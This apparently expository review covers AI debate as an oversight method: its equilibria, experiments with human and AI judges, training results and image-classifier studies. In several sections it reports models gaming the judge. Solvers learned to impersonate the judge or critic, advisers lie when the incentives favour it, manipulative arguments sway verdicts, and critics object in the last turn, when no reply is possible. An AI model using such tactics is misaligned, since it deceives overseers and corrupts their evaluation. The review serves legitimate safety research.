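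Other game-theoretic work on alignment makes different comparisons. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes methods that treat a model as aligned if no rival wins more than half of its pairwise comparisons with it. This criterion measures what evaluators prefer, which may not be what is true. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) notes that a leader does at least as well in a Stackelberg equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under that assumption, a judge whose payoff is accuracy can't lose accuracy by committing first.

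### When the judge decides

A different judge can reverse the ranking even when the players, their rewards and the solution concept stay the same. Suppose the judge in the adviser-and-reviewer game accepts answers at these rates:

| | Reviewer concedes | Reviewer rebuts |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 80% | 30% |
| False answer | 70% | 40% |

For example, the true answer may have exceptions that a reviewer can make sound damning, while the false one is simple and easy to defend. A lone adviser tells the truth, because the truth is worth 80% to it and a lie 70%. In debate, the reviewer gains by rebutting either answer, so the truth is worth 30% to the adviser and a lie 40%. The adviser therefore lies in every Nash equilibrium, including every subgame perfect and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. It also lies if it commits first.

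The one exception is a tie. If the reviewer commits first to rebutting every false answer and exactly 80% of true ones, the adviser gets 40% whether it lies or tells the truth, so it may tell the truth. If the reviewer rebuts more than 80% of true answers, the adviser lies.

The adviser's incentive to tell the truth depends on the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for true and false answers, not on how high those rates are. If rebuttals lowered the rates to 30% for true answers and 20% for false ones, the judge would reject most true answers, but the adviser would still do best by telling the truth. An experiment can therefore find that the adviser's answers improve even though the judge's verdicts get worse.

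Manipulative arguments can change people's judgements enough to reverse a small advantage for the truth. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of each debate to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was defending the truth. If the truth normally won 55% of debates, a shift of that size towards the false side would reduce that to about 46%. The effects might cancel out if both sides were manipulated, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. They also kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, which makes a large effect more likely.

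Whether debate beats other schemes can also depend on the judge. Jiang and colleagues found that having the models cooperate to resolve their disagreement beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger judges.

### Experiments without training

Some early results favoured debate because the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison that year to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Kenton's study found smaller gains over a single consultant. Hammond and Adam-Day add that the study found relatively little benefit over a judge working without help.

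A weak baseline can also make debate look better. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He and his colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They again found that stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate, with no significant gain from stronger consultants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger consultants persuaded judges to agree with them more often, which made the judges less accurate.

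Two more recent experiments used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single consultant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for an assigned answer in three turns of at most 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with a single consultant. The debate group started about 10 points lower, so part of its larger gain may be regression to the mean. The percentages fit groups of only 92 and 80 people, and the 9-point difference between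 the final scores could easily be due to chance in groups that small.

With AI judges, the results varied by model. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* made a fairer comparison by letting the answering model choose its own answer both with and without a critic. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. On code and logic problems, adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made almost no difference for the other two. With a simpler prompt, one of the three gains was only 7 points.

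In the pairs that benefited, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. This strengthens the adviser's incentive to give true answers rather than false ones, at least for the kinds of mistakes these untrained models made. But a trained adviser could look for false answers that the critic handles badly.

### What an average implies about equilibrium

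Average accuracy is weak evidence of what optimal debaters would do, because a debater can choose its answer separately for each question. If each question has one true and one false answer, a debater does best to defend the true answer on any question where that answer wins more than half of the debates.

An average of 57.6% could mean that the truth wins 57.6% of debates on every question, so that optimal debaters would always tell the truth. It could also mean that the truth always wins on about 15% of questions and wins just under half the debates on each of the others. Optimal debaters would then lie on the other 85% or so.

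The same calculation works for a consultant who argues each side equally often. The judge is right more than half the time on a question exactly when it accepts the true answer more often than the false one. An average accuracy *a* above 50% across questions guarantees only that the consultant does better by arguing for the true answer on at least a fraction 2*a* − 1 of them.

| Experiment | Average accuracy | Questions on which the truth pays |
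|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 57.6% | 15% to 100% |
| Carro and colleagues, single consultant | 48.75% | 0% to 97.5% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 70.1% | 40% to 100% |
| COVID-19 claims, single consultant | 60.0% | 20% to 100% |

The last row assumes that the consultants argued each side equally often. The ranges for debate and the single consultant overlap in both experiments, so neither average establishes a robust ranking, even ignoring sampling error. Win rates for individual questions would narrow the ranges, but the results would still describe prompted models, and trained models might find better arguments for either side.

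### Training against the same judge

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one group of runs rewarded a solver for convincing the judge, and another added the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, and by 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions.

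A developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training, so keeping the accuracy gained matters more than reaching a peak 2 points higher. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may have delayed both exploitation of the judge and improvement in mathematics.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained models on mathematics problems. Solvers trained with a critic became more accurate than those trained without one when the judge was weak, but there was no clear difference with a stronger judge. The critic learned to attack every solution. In the longer version of the debate, it agreed at first, then called the solution wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge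 rejected a growing share of correct solutions, but the solver kept improving, which is expected if rebuttals reduce acceptance of wrong solutions even more. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the single-adviser prompts.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser may also depend on the task. When Arcadia Alignment selected solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy on a set of visual puzzles rose by about 20 points. It also gave a single solver enough extra thinking to match the length of a full debate. Debate still did better than this solver on programming problems and the visual puzzles, but worse on formal proofs.

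Wells and colleagues suggest that the order of turns and the judge's criteria determine a debate's equilibria, while the starting model and its prompts affect which one training reaches. Averaging a few runs from similar starting points therefore can't rule out that training from a different starting point would reach a worse equilibrium.

### Optimal play against fixed and trained judges

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the players' best moves to avoid the uncertainties of training. Its judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. A single adviser names one of ten classes and picks all four cells to support it. In debate, the adviser picks two cells and an opponent picks the other two to undermine the claim. The table shows how often the adviser named the correct class when the judge was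 fixed and the players searched every move. "Altered" images lack the simple statistical differences between classes.

| Images | Single adviser | Debate, four turns | No selection of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 50.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Photographs | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
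| Photographs, altered | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

Debate beat the single adviser by 5 to 23 points. But averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four cells did about as well as debate, and better on three of the six sets. The opponent mainly prevented the adviser from finding the rare cells that mislead the judge. Random cells are informative in these images, but random lines from a book may not be.

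The advantage disappeared when the judge could see the adviser's claim and learned from the cells that the players chose. On digits, the adviser was right 94.4% of the time alone, 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debates, and 88% to 89% in four-turn debates. On altered clothing, it was right 75.5% of the time alone, 75.4% to 76.2% in two-turn debates, and 65% to 68% in four-turn debates. In effect, the judge had become a Stackelberg leader, because training adjusted its policy while the players always made their best reply to it. The players searched only a sample of moves in this part of the experiment, so the poor results for four-turn debates may not reflect optimal play.

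If an adviser can present as much evidence in a debate as alone, a judge who commits to the best available rule should do no worse in the debate, because the rule can ignore the opponent. Here, the adviser and the opponent split the four cells that a single adviser would have chosen, so a judge who ignored the opponent would have had only two cells as evidence.
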